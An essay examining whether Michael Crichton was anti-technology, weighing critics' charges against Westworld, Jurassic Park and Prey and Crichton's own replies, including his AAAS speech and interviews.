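# Was Michael Crichton anti-technology? His critics' charges and his replies

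## Crichton's stories and the meanings of "anti-technology"

Michael Crichton (1942–2008) was an American novelist and film director, known for thrillers in which a new technology escapes its makers' control. He studied anthropology at Harvard College and then took a medical degree at Harvard, paying his way by writing paperback thrillers. In *For Younger Readers*, a page of answers for schoolchildren, Crichton wrote that he didn't become a doctor because he could probably support himself by writing and didn't like getting calls at night. His breakthrough novel, *The Andromeda Strain*, came out in 1969, the year he left medical school. He directed his first feature film, *Westworld*, in 1973 and later created the television hospital drama *ER*. According to Maher's essay *Michael Crichton* (2013), everything he published after *The Andromeda Strain* was a bestseller.

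Scientists and reviewers came to call Crichton's work anti-science or technophobic. The main disputes were over *Jurassic Park* (1990), with its cloned dinosaurs, *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of tiny machines, and *State of Fear* (2004), a thriller about global warming. Crichton thought his critics had misread him. Part of the difficulty is that "anti-technology" can mean several things, which his early work helps to distinguish.

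Crichton wrote techno-thrillers, suspense stories whose plots depend on a technology described in realistic detail, and many of them follow the same pattern. People build or capture something powerful, and those in charge are sure they control it. Somebody notices a sign of trouble, the others explain it away, and they lose control. In *The Andromeda Strain*, scientists wrongly believe they have contained a microorganism from space inside a desert research station. In *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons put a computer in a man's brain to control his violent seizures, and he becomes more dangerous. The Paris Review describes Crichton's characters as living in an "illusion of safety" before the disaster.

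### *Westworld*

*Westworld*, which Crichton wrote and directed, has every part of the pattern. Guests pay $1,000 a day at a resort called Delos to live among lifelike robots in copies of the Old West, medieval Europe or ancient Rome. They may shoot the robots or sleep with them. A sensor in each gun stops it from firing at anything warm. When guests arrive, they hear over a loudspeaker that nothing can go wrong.

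The warning comes in a staff meeting. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Westworld (1973)*, a supervisor reports that breakdowns used to match the computers' prediction of 0.3 for each 24-hour period. About six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World began to climb, and it doubled in a week. The staff found and fixed a humidity problem, but the rate kept rising. Then Medieval World began to have trouble, followed by Western World, and a growing share of the failures were in the robots' central mechanisms. The supervisor says the pattern resembles an infectious disease. A colleague finds it "difficult to believe in a disease of machinery". The reply is that these machines are almost as complicated as living organisms, that other computers designed some of them, and that "We don't know exactly how they work."

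Next a robot rattlesnake bites a guest. One staff member wants to close the resort for a month, but another calls that rash. They decide to tell the public that Delos is overbooked, admit nobody new and look after the guests already inside. When a robot serving-maid then refuses a guest's advances, against her programming, someone in the control room asks whether the park will shut and is told that "the directors feel to close down now would hurt tourist confidence." The following morning a robot knight kills a guest. The supervisors finally cut the power, but the robots keep running on stored charge, some for up to twelve hours, and the electric doors trap the supervisors in the control room, where they suffocate.

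Most viewers of *Westworld* remember Yul Brynner's robot gunslinger, who kills one of the two heroes and hunts the other through the park. Crichton complained about this in a February 1985 interview, Compute!'s *Michael Crichton*. He pointed to the discussion about closing the resort and said that "the movie was as much about that decision as anything." He added that people make technology and that it is "a manifestation of how we think", so foolish or egotistical thinking produces nuclear winters and cars that won't brake. He was speaking twelve years after the film, with a computer game to promote, and may have tidied up his account of what he intended. But the dialogue supports that account, since the staff return to the question of closing more than once before anyone dies.

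Crichton made smaller claims for the film at the time. In his introduction to the published screenplay, quoted in Kali Wallace's *Westworld* (Reactor, 2026), he wrote that the film "was not intended to be profound" and that the goal was entertainment. Wallace thinks the film mainly criticizes corporate profit-chasing, and wishes Crichton had done more with that criticism. In Paste's *Westworld Saw Machines Supersede Humanity 50 Years Ago*, Kenneth Lowe emphasizes human error, writing that in Crichton's best-known works the technology usually works and the people operating it are fatally fallible. This understates the failure of the machines at Delos, which go wrong for reasons nobody ever discovers. The human failure lies in how the staff and directors respond over the next six weeks.

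### What the film is a warning about

Bigliardi (2019) makes the fullest attempt to settle the matter in *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work*, a study of *Westworld*, its 1976 sequel *Futureworld* and the 1980 television series *Beyond Westworld*. Following Daniel Dinello's 2005 book *Technophobia!*, the study defines technophobia as "an aversion to, dislike of, or suspicion of technology" that need not be irrational or neurotic. Bigliardi then asks what exactly about technology the audience has reason to fear, and reviews other critics' answers.

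The robots are the obvious thing to fear in the story. Antonio Fabozzi saw a machines' rebellion in which the robots stand for exploited workers. Despina Kakoudaki linked their killing spree to fears of racial uprising and class war, though she allowed that it may be a mere malfunction. Bigliardi objects that these critics soon turn away from the robots themselves. They explain the fear by the way people exploit the robots, or by the kind of technology the robots represent and how the technicians handle it.

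There are problems with reading the film as a story about capitalism. Larry Alan Busk called Delos a "playground of aggression", where the guests are always cowboys and lords and never miners or serfs, and Bigliardi grants that the film emphasizes the price and the escapism. But Delos has no visible owner, and the audience never sees a board meeting. Peter, the surviving hero, is one of the exploiters and ought to lose on this reading. Viewers also can't tell whether the same robots would have been safe if the people running them hadn't cared about profit. And reading the film as an allegory of capitalism's collapse doesn't explain why Crichton chose technology as the image for it when he could have used many others.

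Bigliardi is a little unfair to this reading. He attributes the worry about tourist confidence to the supervisors, but in the dialogue it is the directors' view, and they have evidently decided the matter off screen. Commercial pressure keeps the park open, though it doesn't cause the robots to malfunction.

The scientists disagree with one another, which is a problem for critics who blame them. Lacy Barca presents them as instruments of larger forces, there to keep the customers satisfied. Yet one supervisor sees the danger clearly, and his colleagues seem to Bigliardi more unconvinced than greedy.

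That leaves the opposition between technology and nature, or technology and humanity. Crichton's script gives it some support. He originally had the gunslinger die on a medieval rack because he liked the idea of a simple machine destroying a complex one, but he dropped the scene as stagey. Bigliardi replies that the supervisor's speech undermines the contrast. In that speech, the robots are nearly as complex as living things and catch something like a disease, so the trouble starts where they most resemble nature.

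Bigliardi also takes seriously the possibility that the story has no message. The plot has holes, since nobody explains why the robots carry real guns or what protects the guests from a sword. He thinks it would be a poor result to stop there, because an audience could learn nothing from a fear without a definite object, and he proposes hubris instead. The Greek word usually means a pride that offends the gods, but Bigliardi uses it for a mismatch between what people think they can do and what they can do, and in particular for the belief that they understand a thing fully and can therefore control it fully. Hubris in this sense involves no gods and requires no pride or arrogance, since "it is enough that you think you have enough understanding when you don't." Wanting to understand something, or to have some control over it, is harmless by this account.

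Bigliardi concludes from this that fear of technology makes sense as a fear of overconfidence in it. He denies that his reading, or the film, justifies rejecting technology altogether. Understanding and control come in degrees, he argues, and people can prefer more of both without supposing that either is perfect. The characters also save themselves with technology, using explosives to get Peter out of jail and acid to damage the gunslinger's sight. Bigliardi even thinks the parks and the androids were well worth developing.

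This account of the supervisors is convincing because it fits the disease speech and the decision to stay open without making them villains. Other parts are strained. Bigliardi extends hubris to the robots, who supposedly overrate their own powers, but the gunslinger never shows any sign of judging its abilities. He also suggests that Crichton may have left flaws in the film on purpose, as a lesson in human limits. The flaws are more likely due to the film's low budget, which Wallace puts at about $1.25 million.

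Bigliardi still calls the film technophobic. Dinello's definition of the term includes suspicion of technology, which *Westworld* encourages. So a critic can accurately call the film technophobic without having shown that Crichton was against technology.

### Four charges

Critics have made at least four separate complaints against Crichton under these labels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

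Calling Crichton "anti-technology" can mean that he disliked technology, which can be checked against what he did and said. It can also mean that his stories frightened the public. His private enthusiasms don't refute this second charge, because a writer who loves machines can still scare millions of people with them. Steven Goldman, one of the critics in Bigliardi's survey, noticed that Hollywood directors who are themselves "techno-freaks", such as George Lucas, make films in which technology is the enemy.

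Anyone who knows the field can check the science in Crichton's stories, but its accuracy doesn't show whether he was hostile to technology. In the novel *Congo* (1980), the characters hunt for diamonds to build a new generation of computers because silicon chips have supposedly become as small and fast as they ever will. Maher rightly calls this "spectacularly wrong", but it is the mistake of someone excited about the next machine. *Westworld* is nearly the opposite case, a frightening film whose speculation held up well. The fault that spreads among its robots is a fair description of a computer virus, written before the term was in common use, as Wallace points out in an essay in Reactor.

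The last complaint is that Crichton taught readers to distrust experts. This concerns people and institutions rather than technology, so it could apply even to a book with no invention in it. *Westworld* is ambiguous on this point. The man who gives the warning is an expert, and he is right, but the colleagues who doubt him are experts too. A viewer could conclude that experts should listen to a worried colleague, or that experts don't know what they are doing.

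Critics used "anti-science" in the same two ways. Some meant that Crichton was hostile to science as a way of finding things out, and others meant that he was likely to turn the public against it, whatever his own feelings.

### Crichton and computers

Whether Crichton disliked technology is the easiest of these questions to answer, at least where computers are concerned. In the comments under Maher's essay, Andrew Plotkin wrote that science fiction fans had thought of Crichton as "technophobic", a writer always looking for shinier bogeymen, though he admitted to having read only the back covers after *Jurassic Park*. Maher disagreed, answering that the plot summaries do give that impression, but that Crichton was fascinated by technology and something has to run amok in an airport thriller.

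The record supports Maher. In the 1960s Crichton ran the data for his college thesis on an IBM mainframe that, as he remembered it, took up a whole building at Harvard. According to *Spotlight on Michael Crichton's Technological Developments*, a page on his official website, students were not allowed to touch the machine, so he made up the punch cards himself. For *Westworld* he wanted the gunslinger's view to look like a machine's, and decided to use a machine to make it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory offered to process two minutes of film in nine months for $200,000. John Whitney Jr. did the job in four months for $20,000, and the official site's page on *Westworld* calls it the first feature film to process imagery by computer. On the same page Crichton describes zip codes as a concession to machines, with advantages and disadvantages, and says it is "inevitable that we accommodate ourselves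 to the machines we need".

By the end of the 1970s Crichton was writing on a word processor. He bought an Apple II and taught himself the programming language BASIC so that he could follow the work of his programmers, who were building software to work out film budgets. He shared a technical Academy Award for the software in 1995. He also designed an adventure game, *Amazon*, and wrote some of its code. By the time of *Michael Crichton* (Staples, 1985), an interview for the magazine *Creative Computing*, he owned seven machines. In the interview he defended hackers, arguing that nobody minds a film director who eats and sleeps movies, so nobody should object to a person wrapped up in computers. *From Congo to Amazon* (Maher, 2013) reprints part of an earlier piece he wrote for the magazine, in which he called computer technology "a force of human evolution" and added that computers show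 people the limits of rationality as well as its benefits.

This evidence is all about computers. A person can love his Apple computer and still be wary of genetic engineering, so the evidence doesn't show what Crichton thought about every technology he wrote about.

Crichton addressed the fear of computers in his 1983 book *Electronic Life: How to Think About Computers*. He arranged it as a glossary, with one entry titled "Afraid of Computers (everybody is)", according to *Electronic Life*, a 2002 Slashdot review by stern. In the last entry, he asks whether these are the final days before the machines take over. Kirkus Reviews' *Electronic Life* summarizes his answer as saying that computers are stupid machines and that people, with their non-rational ways of dealing with one another, remain supreme. The reviewer found these "comforting words" for anyone with computer fear. The Christian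 Science Monitor's *Don't be afraid* took its title from the same advice. Crichton told beginners to plunge in, keep a notebook of their mistakes and remember that "it's only a machine."

The book was not deeply researched. The Slashdot reviewer counted four hard facts in its three pages on computer crime, and Crichton dismissed computer games as the hula hoops of the 1980s. The book also didn't press readers to buy a computer. Crichton told them they probably didn't need one, any more than they needed a television, and he later said he had written the book as much to suggest problems with computers as to encourage people to use them.

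## Jurassic Park and the charge that it was anti-science

*Jurassic Park* (1990) returns to the idea of *Westworld*, a theme park whose attractions kill people, and replaces the robots with dinosaurs. John Hammond, an elderly tycoon, owns a company that recovers dinosaur DNA from biting insects preserved in amber. His scientists fill the gaps with DNA from living animals and clone fifteen species on an island off Costa Rica. Before the park opens, Hammond brings in a few visitors to inspect it, including the paleontologist Alan Grant and the mathematician Ian Malcolm. The animals escape and kill many people. Steven Spielberg's film came out in June 1993 and took in about $912 million, and many people know the story only from the film.

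### Who called it anti-science

The fullest statement of the charge comes from Crichton himself. Introducing their January 1999 interview with him, Playboy's John Rezek and David Sheff wrote that the book "earned the ire of academics who claimed it was antiscience", but they didn't name any. Crichton told them that people had made the accusation to his face, saying that by "expressing concerns about the negative impact of science and technology" he was feeding the public's fears and making it harder for science to progress.

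The most specific version of the charge is hearsay. In *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you* (2003), a review of a later Crichton novel, Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote that a geneticist friend had told him *Jurassic Park* set back public perception of genetic engineering by a decade. Phoenix didn't name the friend or give any evidence for the figure, so the remark shows at most that one geneticist felt this way.

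The first reviewers were more relaxed. In *Pterrified by Pterodactyls* (1990), written for the New York Times Book Review, the novelist Gary Jennings found the plot mechanical but thought the introduction alone was worth the price of the book. He called the introduction's account "true, and frightening", and noted that the novel's scientists are "merely money-mad", unlike the mad scientists usual in the genre. In a New York Times review included in Book Marks' *If we are gone tomorrow the earth will not miss us*, Christopher Lehmann-Haupt considered the novel another version of the Frankenstein myth and easily Crichton's best so far. When the film came out, Time's *Behind the Magic of Jurassic Park* described the book as a dark musing on the hubris that can infect both science and capitalism.

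The biologist Richard Dawkins objected to the storytelling. As Crichton later quoted him, Dawkins said that the natural world is fascinating in its own right and doesn't need human drama. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould reviewed the novel and the film in "Dinomania", a 1993 essay for The New York Review of Books, under a headline about whether museums would follow Hollywood's treatment of dinosaurs. Gould was also wary of the money in the craze. The London Review of Books quotes his phrase about schemes to "turn the Jungian substrate into profits". The substrate was a fascination with dinosaurs that he thought was archetypal.

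### What goes wrong on the island

Crichton opens the novel with an introduction on the real biotechnology industry. As Jennings summarizes it, commercial companies are taking over genetic research, the researchers have become their employees, patents hide many of the discoveries, and no governing body is competent to control the experiments. The work "is done in secret, and in haste, and for profit." Hammond is also driven by profit, and says he gave up on genetically engineered drugs because the obstacles to making money were too great. He argues that governments don't intervene in entertainment, since nobody needs it, and that if he charges $5,000 a day for his park, "who is going to stop me?"

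Much of the disaster follows from the way Hammond runs the park. He depends on a single programmer, Dennis Nedry. In the novel, the company won't tell Nedry what his system is for, then demands extensive changes and threatens him when he asks for more money. Nedry shuts down the security systems so that he can steal embryos for a rival firm. Schulman (2013) points out in *Jurassic Generation* that the fences need both working software and constant electricity, and lose both. After restarting the computers, the staff don't notice for hours that the park is running on backup power, which doesn't feed the fences.

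The best example is the animal count. The park's computers track the dinosaurs, and the staff have set the expected number at 238. The program finds 238 every time. When Malcolm asks them to raise the expected number, it finds 292. The designers had worried only about losing animals, so they wrote a program that stopped counting once it reached the expected total. Schulman describes a similar mistake earlier in the book, when a researcher sends a laboratory a half-eaten specimen along with his guess at the species. Nobody at the laboratory can identify it, so the laboratory repeats his guess, which he takes as confirmation.

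Hammond also ignores good advice from his own staff. His chief geneticist, Henry Wu, suggests breeding slower and more docile dinosaurs. Wu argues that the animals are approximations anyway, because the scientists have patched so much of the DNA. Hammond insists on "real" dinosaurs. Schulman finds Wu's proposal crass but thinks Wu understands what they are making better than Hammond does.

A competent manager could have prevented nearly all of this, but not the extra animals. The scientists had made every dinosaur female, and none of them foresaw that frog DNA would allow some to change sex and breed. A full count would have revealed the young sooner, but only after they had hatched.

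### Malcolm's case against science

Malcolm would say that some surprise like this was certain. He works on chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which a tiny difference at the start can completely change the outcome. John Lienhard, in University of Houston's *Jurassic Park*, compares it to the old rhyme about the kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail. Malcolm applies the theory to the park before he has seen it. In a passage on Crichton's official site, another character asks whether he shouldn't look at the island first, and Malcolm answers that the details don't matter and that he is "totally confident" in his theory.

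Chaos theory alone can't show that the animals will get out, because a system can be unpredictable in its details and still stay within limits. Nobody can forecast Chicago's weather for a particular day next January, but it will almost certainly be colder than in July. Malcolm therefore adds a claim about evolution, that "life escapes all barriers", but this is too strong, since zoos hold tigers for decades. Schulman worries that people now invoke the story's lesson against technologies such as nuclear energy, which aren't unpredictable in the way that concerned Crichton.

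Malcolm also makes complaints about science itself that better staffing at the park would not answer. In the film he tells Hammond that his scientists "were so preoccupied with whether or not they could" that they never asked whether they should. In the novel, badly injured and on morphine, he goes further. He says science is a belief system several hundred years old that no longer fits the world, as happened to the medieval system before it. In his view, people can use science to build a nuclear reactor but not to decide against building one.

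Any evidence that the book is anti-science in the stronger sense is in these speeches, so it matters whether Crichton agreed with them. Some readers assumed he did. Lehmann-Haupt quoted Malcolm's speech about how little the earth would miss us and called the thought part of "Mr. Crichton's frightening vision". Lienhard also quoted Malcolm and attributed the message to Crichton. They had reason to, because events in the novel prove Malcolm right and Crichton said similar things in his own voice. Schulman quotes a 1993 interview in which he said that "science is too important to leave to scientists." He told Playboy he was worried about "scientific advances without consideration of their consequences", which is close to Malcolm's line about could and should.

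Crichton didn't share Malcolm's view that science had run its course. In Writers Write's November 2002 *Interview With Michael Crichton*, he repeated that science was too important to leave to the scientists, but he called society "tremendously dependent on science and technology" and said that he would have died long ago in an earlier age, adding, "So there is no going back." In the same interview, he complained about humanistic critics who didn't know what scientists do and about people who "scare the public with absurd risks".

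The plot doesn't support a rejection of science either. Malcolm is a mathematician arguing from a theory. Grant's knowledge of dinosaurs helps keep him alive, and an eleven-year-old who understands computers fixes much of what the adults have broken. Malcolm even shows some of the overconfidence he condemns, since he is completely certain about a place he has never visited. Crichton probably used him to voice a real worry about careless research and had him make claims that went well beyond what Crichton believed. But someone who had read only the novel couldn't have known which of Malcolm's opinions Crichton shared.

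Film audiences heard less of this. Lienhard calls the film's Malcolm "a pretty minor figure" compared with the one in the book, and Mockingbird's *Welcome to JP* (2016) observes that the films, though cautionary tales, are all "shot and scored for maximum grandeur". Hammond, whom dinosaurs eat in the novel, leaves the island alive in Spielberg's film. Crichton seems to have noticed the loss, since the Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that he told an audience at Harvard Medical School he could explain what had happened to the "intellectual content" of *Jurassic Park*.

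### Crichton's replies

Crichton conceded much of the charge in his earliest replies. Meyerson Strategy, a blog with a recording of his talk at Chicago's Field Museum on August 21, 1993, two months after the film opened, quotes him as saying that his work had been "critical of science in a variety of ways ever since I began." He explained that a wonderful future often doesn't make a very interesting story. But he also had serious concerns about biotechnology. He had "no hope" that government could act as a watchdog over a field that was "changing every two minutes", and he said, "My wish would be for the scientists themselves to exercise caution."

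Crichton left the remedy to scientists, which somebody who rejected science as a way of finding things out would hardly do. It was still an odd remedy, because in the same year he was saying that science was too important to leave to scientists. The novel's introduction complains that nobody regulates the industry, yet he thought regulation was hopeless and didn't trust the researchers to manage alone, so he had identified a problem without much idea who should solve it.

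That September he told Southwest Airlines' magazine, in an excerpt reprinted on his site, that he had shown the book to some biotechnologist friends in Hawaii. He had feared they would dislike it because it was "critical of biotechnology". He had meant that "we shouldn't make dinosaurs", but their response was "Why not?" The first to read it, a very famous biotechnologist by Crichton's account, finished and said excitedly, "It can be done!" Crichton added that the book had stimulated a fair amount of research. If so, it did little to hold scientists back, but it also didn't persuade them to be careful.

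#### Museums and dinosaurs

Crichton was less patient by the time of the *Playboy* interview. He called the idea that he was impeding science "baloney" and asked why, if *Jurassic Park* put people off science, so many natural history museums were running shows named after it. He said the museums could see that such stories arouse "tremendous interest and enthusiasm", more than scientists generally do.

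This answers anyone who thought that the story would make people bored with science or hostile to all of it, but it doesn't answer the geneticists. People can queue to see a tyrannosaur skeleton and still be uneasy about cloning or genetically engineered food. The story also didn't create the interest in dinosaurs. Marek Kohn, in *They're back and this time it's personal*, wrote that *Jurassic Park* had "crowned but not initiated" the dinosaur craze. Crichton also recalls on his site that he put the project aside in 1981 because of "an enormous mania about dinosaurs in America" and didn't want to appear to be riding a fashion.

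Crichton gave Playboy a better argument when the interviewers asked about cloning. When he was in medical school, hospitals began using mechanical respirators before anyone had settled when to switch them off. The machines saved accident victims who only needed help through a crisis, but they also kept alive people who would otherwise have died of pneumonia, and doctors had to make decisions once left to nature. Crichton thought biotechnology was going the same way. He credited the respirators with saving lives, but objected to adopting a technology before settling the limits on its use.

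#### Films and fantasy

Crichton made his most detailed defence in January 1999, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Anaheim, California. The association's journal, *Science*, printed the speech as "Ritual Abuse, Hot Air, and Missed Opportunities", and The Independent ran an edited text, *Making dinosaurs is merely a fantasy* (1999). When scientists told him, as they often did, that the media misunderstood them, he replied that they misunderstood the media.

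Crichton began by arguing that scientists have no special grievance because every profession looks bad in the movies. Lawyers are unscrupulous, he said, doctors uncaring and policemen psychopaths. He was exaggerating for effect and knew it, since he had created *ER*, a series about caring doctors. His argument is a fair reply to scientists who felt personally insulted, but *Jurassic Park* is a weak example because its heroes include a paleontologist and a botanist. Crichton also denied that movies reflect society's attitudes. Even if he was right, a film that doesn't reflect public opinion might still change it, and his critics were talking about the film's influence.

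Crichton next addressed accuracy. He said the story is a fantasy because nobody can make a dinosaur, and asked, "How can accuracy have any meaning in a fantasy?" When reporters asked whether he had visited genetic engineering firms, he wondered why he should have, since they didn't know how to make a dinosaur either. He replied to Dawkins, whom he said he very much admired, that he had put people in the story because he wanted to revive the "corny movies" of his childhood, such as *King Kong*, in which people and dinosaurs appear together. He even said, "The natural world is irrelevant."

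This works as an answer to Dawkins, and it also answers the specialists' complaints that Schulman lists, for instance that the real *Velociraptor* was smaller and had feathers. The literary lineage is sound too. Richard Fallon and David Hone (2025) devote a chapter of *Palaeontology in Public* to Crichton, Arthur Conan Doyle and "palaeontological fiction", and Hone's podcast, Terrible Lizards, describes the chapter as being about the odd parallels between *Jurassic Park* and Conan Doyle's *The Lost World*. But Conan Doyle's dinosaurs survived naturally on a remote plateau, as the creatures in *King Kong* did on a remote island, while Crichton added genetic engineers who made them. His critics were objecting to that part of the story.

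The fantasy defence also conflicts with what he said elsewhere. In 1993 he had told the airline magazine that he would be "very surprised" if scientists didn't revive some extinct animals, possibly within a decade. According to his site, he spent years trying to make the story more credible. He also prefaced the novel with an essay about a real industry, which Jennings took as fact. Crichton can't fairly ask readers to take the book's warning seriously and then call it all make-believe when a scientist objects.

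The conflict came out at the AAAS meeting itself. In *Crichton hid the real horror tales* (1999), Steve Connor reported Crichton's remark that people in biotechnology had told him stories that "scared the Jesus out of me", about lines of research they had abandoned as too dangerous. Crichton said he could have written something more likely and more horrific than *Jurassic Park* but didn't want to put it in front of millions of readers. This restraint counts in his favor, since a writer bent on frightening people would have used the material, but it also shows that he considered the danger real. He told the same meeting that a film-maker should establish "an early plausibility" to carry the audience through the less plausible parts. This is good storytelling advice, but it also explains why a geneticist might worry that audiences would believe too much.

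#### Boosterism

Crichton's best argument was his last, when he was asked why stories about science are so negative. He said first that people enjoy being frightened. The more important reason, he thought, was that science and technology receive "relentless, round-the-clock boosterism", which oversells the virtues of each new invention and understates its drawbacks. He reminded the scientists of the friendly atom, the paperless office, the crisis of too much leisure and the universal education that television was supposed to bring, and said that people were making the same utopian claims about the Internet. Everyone knows that technology is a mixed blessing, he argued, so the fears have to appear somewhere, and stories are a good place for them.

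Crichton accepted that *Jurassic Park* was frightening and gave a reason why a society might want frightening stories. His examples of failed promises are good, and his reply fits a novel in which Hammond is above all a salesman.

Crichton's argument has two weaknesses. First, he overstated it when he told Playboy that "None of these advances have been as good as they originally claimed to be", which is hard to square with his own 2002 remarks about vaccination and the decline in infant deaths. Second, people's need to express their doubts about technology doesn't make any particular fear reasonable, so a story that meets that need can still leave them afraid of the wrong thing.

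Reviewers found hubris in the story, but in the Playboy interview and The Independent's text of the speech, Crichton neither used that word nor said that his target was bad management. In 1985 he had defended *Westworld* by pointing to the decision to keep the resort open. That defence would have suited *Jurassic Park* at least as well, since its park has uncounted animals and only one programmer, who is unhappy, and it would have been stronger than his points about museums or fantasy.

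### Effects on the public

Little in what people did afterwards suggests that the story turned them against science. Schulman, who saw the film just after first grade, thinks it probably did more than anything else to convince his generation that science is cool. He suspects this would have surprised and frustrated Crichton, who had meant the story as a warning. /Film's *How Jurassic Park Author Michael Crichton Felt About Critics*, a recent defence of Crichton, cites a 2018 Guardian report that many people who grew up with the film went into paleontology and contributed to a surge of discoveries. This evidence is second-hand, and nobody can say how many of them would have become paleontologists anyway. Linda Hall Library's *Ian Malcolm* (2024) credits the film with introducing many people to chaos theory.

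The best evidence comes from research on ancient DNA, genetic material recovered from long-dead organisms. Elizabeth Jones, who interviewed more than fifty scientists for her history of the field, says in NC State's *Exploring the Origins of Molecular Paleontology* that the work began around 1980 and that researchers were studying insects in amber well before Crichton wrote his novel. She argues that *Jurassic Park* then made the field a "celebrity science", in which public expectations influenced grants, publications and recruitment. *Growing up in the spotlight*, a discussion of her book from the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, adds that the franchise "oversold the field of ancient DNA in every particular" and that the media attention brought more funding opportunities.

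Jurassic Park seems to have helped researchers in the branch of science closest to its plot get funding, partly by raising hopes that they couldn't meet. Crichton complained about this kind of hype.

These findings concern paleontologists and people who study old DNA. They don't measure public opinion of genetic engineering before and after 1990, so Phoenix's friend could still have been right. Schulman suggests a different harm, to critics of biotechnology. He argues that *Jurassic Park* became so famous that anyone who raises a concern about a new technology risks sounding like a character in it, and opponents can dismiss the concern as a cliché. He also thinks Crichton chose the wrong danger. He believes the future of biotechnology lies in changing human beings, by selecting and enhancing children, and that this could go badly even if everything worked as intended.

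## Prey and the charge of technophobia

In Crichton's *Prey*, published in November 2002, the danger comes from tiny machines instead of dinosaurs. Jack Forman, an unemployed programmer, looks after three children while his wife, Julia, works long hours for Xymos, a company that makes flying robots smaller than a blood cell. The robots act together as a camera, and Xymos hopes to sell them to the US Army for reconnaissance. When the Army withdraws its funding, Julia tries to turn the robots into a medical device and tests them on herself. A swarm escapes into the Nevada desert, where it multiplies, evolves and hunts animals and people. Another strain takes over the minds of Julia and some colleagues. Jack destroys the robots with a virus that attacks bacteria, and learns that Xymos released the desert swarm on purpose so that it would adapt to the wild.

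The swarm runs on software that Jack wrote, modeled on predators and prey. Software of this general kind existed outside the novel. Crichton explained in *An Interview with Michael Crichton*, which MostlyFiction reprinted from his publisher, HarperCollins, that programmers create large numbers of "agents" inside a computer and let them cooperate or compete. Nobody can predict exactly what the agents will do together. A passage in Goodreads' *Prey Quotes* compares programming them to telling a five-year-old to go and change his clothes. He may do it, or do something else and never come back.

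### Nanotechnology and grey goo

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of nanometers, or billionths of a meter. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested the idea in 1959, and by 2002 manufacturers were using nanoscale materials in sunscreens and stain-resistant fabrics. Crichton's robots draw more on K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny factories that could build other machines, including copies of themselves.

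Assemblers are frightening because they could copy themselves. If one assembler copied itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 16 million after a day. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this sort could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." This imagined disaster became known as grey goo. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, revived the worry in a *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research.

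### Crichton's introduction

Crichton opens *Prey* with a non-fiction essay, "Artificial Evolution in the Twenty-first Century". He starts from the claim that the biosphere is too complicated for anyone to predict how an action will affect it. In an extract in Agent Palmer's *Prey Highlights Man's Folly in the Face of Technology*, he writes that even "our most enlightened efforts" have bad results, either because people didn't understand enough or because the world responded in unexpected ways. He draws the fairly mild conclusion that this unpredictability is "not an argument for inaction" but "a powerful argument for caution", and for holding all beliefs tentatively.

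Crichton is gloomier about whether people will take the advice. He writes that each generation blames earlier mistakes on less able minds and then confidently makes its own. He predicts that "our self-deluded recklessness will collide with our growing technological power" this century. He expects one such collision where nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing meet, because all three can release things that copy themselves.

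Crichton also quoted people in the field. Jim Pinto's *Nanotech & self-organizing systems* (2003) reproduces two of the quotations. Drexler said he was "quite queasy about the consequences of this technology". J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years, and thought these might be "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity".

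Readers of *Jurassic Park* had to guess how far Crichton agreed with Ian Malcolm, but here he was speaking for himself. He was more moderate than Malcolm, who had been certain that the park would fail. But if, as Crichton argued, nobody can foresee the consequences of anything, then nobody can foresee the consequences of caution either, and delaying a cancer treatment can kill people too. A better reason to take special care with self-copying machines is that they may be impossible to recall after a mistake. Crichton also went against his own advice to be tentative by stating that the collision will happen.

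### "Bush-league Mary Shelley"

*Be Afraid*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in December 2002, made the broadest attack. The reviewer enjoyed *Prey* as a thriller but counted it among Crichton's "ever-expanding oeuvre of technophobic thrillers", along with *The Terminal Man*, *The Andromeda Strain* and *Runaway*, a film about evil robots. The review called him "our generation's bush-league Mary Shelley", after the author of *Frankenstein*. 20th Century Fox had already bought the film rights, and the reviewer thought it unfortunate that the message would therefore reach tens of millions of people.

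*Prey* is technophobic in the loose sense, which requires only suspicion of technology. The reviewer went further and accused Crichton of "self-righteous opposition to technological innovation", while granting that he loved "the gadgets that make life easier for best-selling novelists". The joke weakens the charge, since someone who keeps buying new machines doesn't oppose innovation in general. The reviewer also thought the introduction showed that Crichton "wholeheartedly agrees" with Joy. Crichton shared Joy's fears but stopped well short of his call to abandon research, saying that unpredictability was no argument for inaction.

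The reviewer was more convincing in arguing that Crichton's plots didn't need the technophobia. The review suggested a *Jurassic Park* in which anti-biotechnology radicals try to kill the cloned dinosaurs and the paleontologist saves them. That version would have had just as much action, so Crichton made the science go wrong by choice.

#### Precautions

The review then considered the evidence that people rush into misusing powerful technologies and found "practically none." Doctors put computerized probes in the brain to control Parkinson's disease, not to control minds. NASA set up elaborate containment and decontamination systems for astronauts returning from the moon, rather than carelessly bringing back viruses from space.

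The Parkinson's example is a little unfair to *The Terminal Man*, in which surgeons are also treating an illness and the treatment goes wrong. Still, the success of real implants suggests the novel is a poor guide to how such treatments usually turn out.

NASA isolated its astronauts in 1969 because people took seriously the possibility that they might bring back something harmful, which is the fear behind *The Andromeda Strain*. Those precautions don't show that the danger was imaginary, so the example supports Crichton's advice to be careful. But it undermines his prediction that people won't be. He wrote that it was hard to imagine our species behaving more cautiously than it had in the past, and that past includes NASA's precautions.

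Researchers were also taking precautions with nanotechnology. Drexler's Foresight Institute had drafted safety guidelines that discouraged machines that could reproduce on their own in nature. In eWeek's *Growing Smaller*, Glenn Reynolds, a law professor, suggested limiting how many generations a device could reproduce. The article noted that this limit would have left Crichton without a plot. In a review quoted by Nanotechnology Now, Reynolds complained that the novel's disaster required researchers who were stupid, criminally negligent and willing to violate the consensus on safety.

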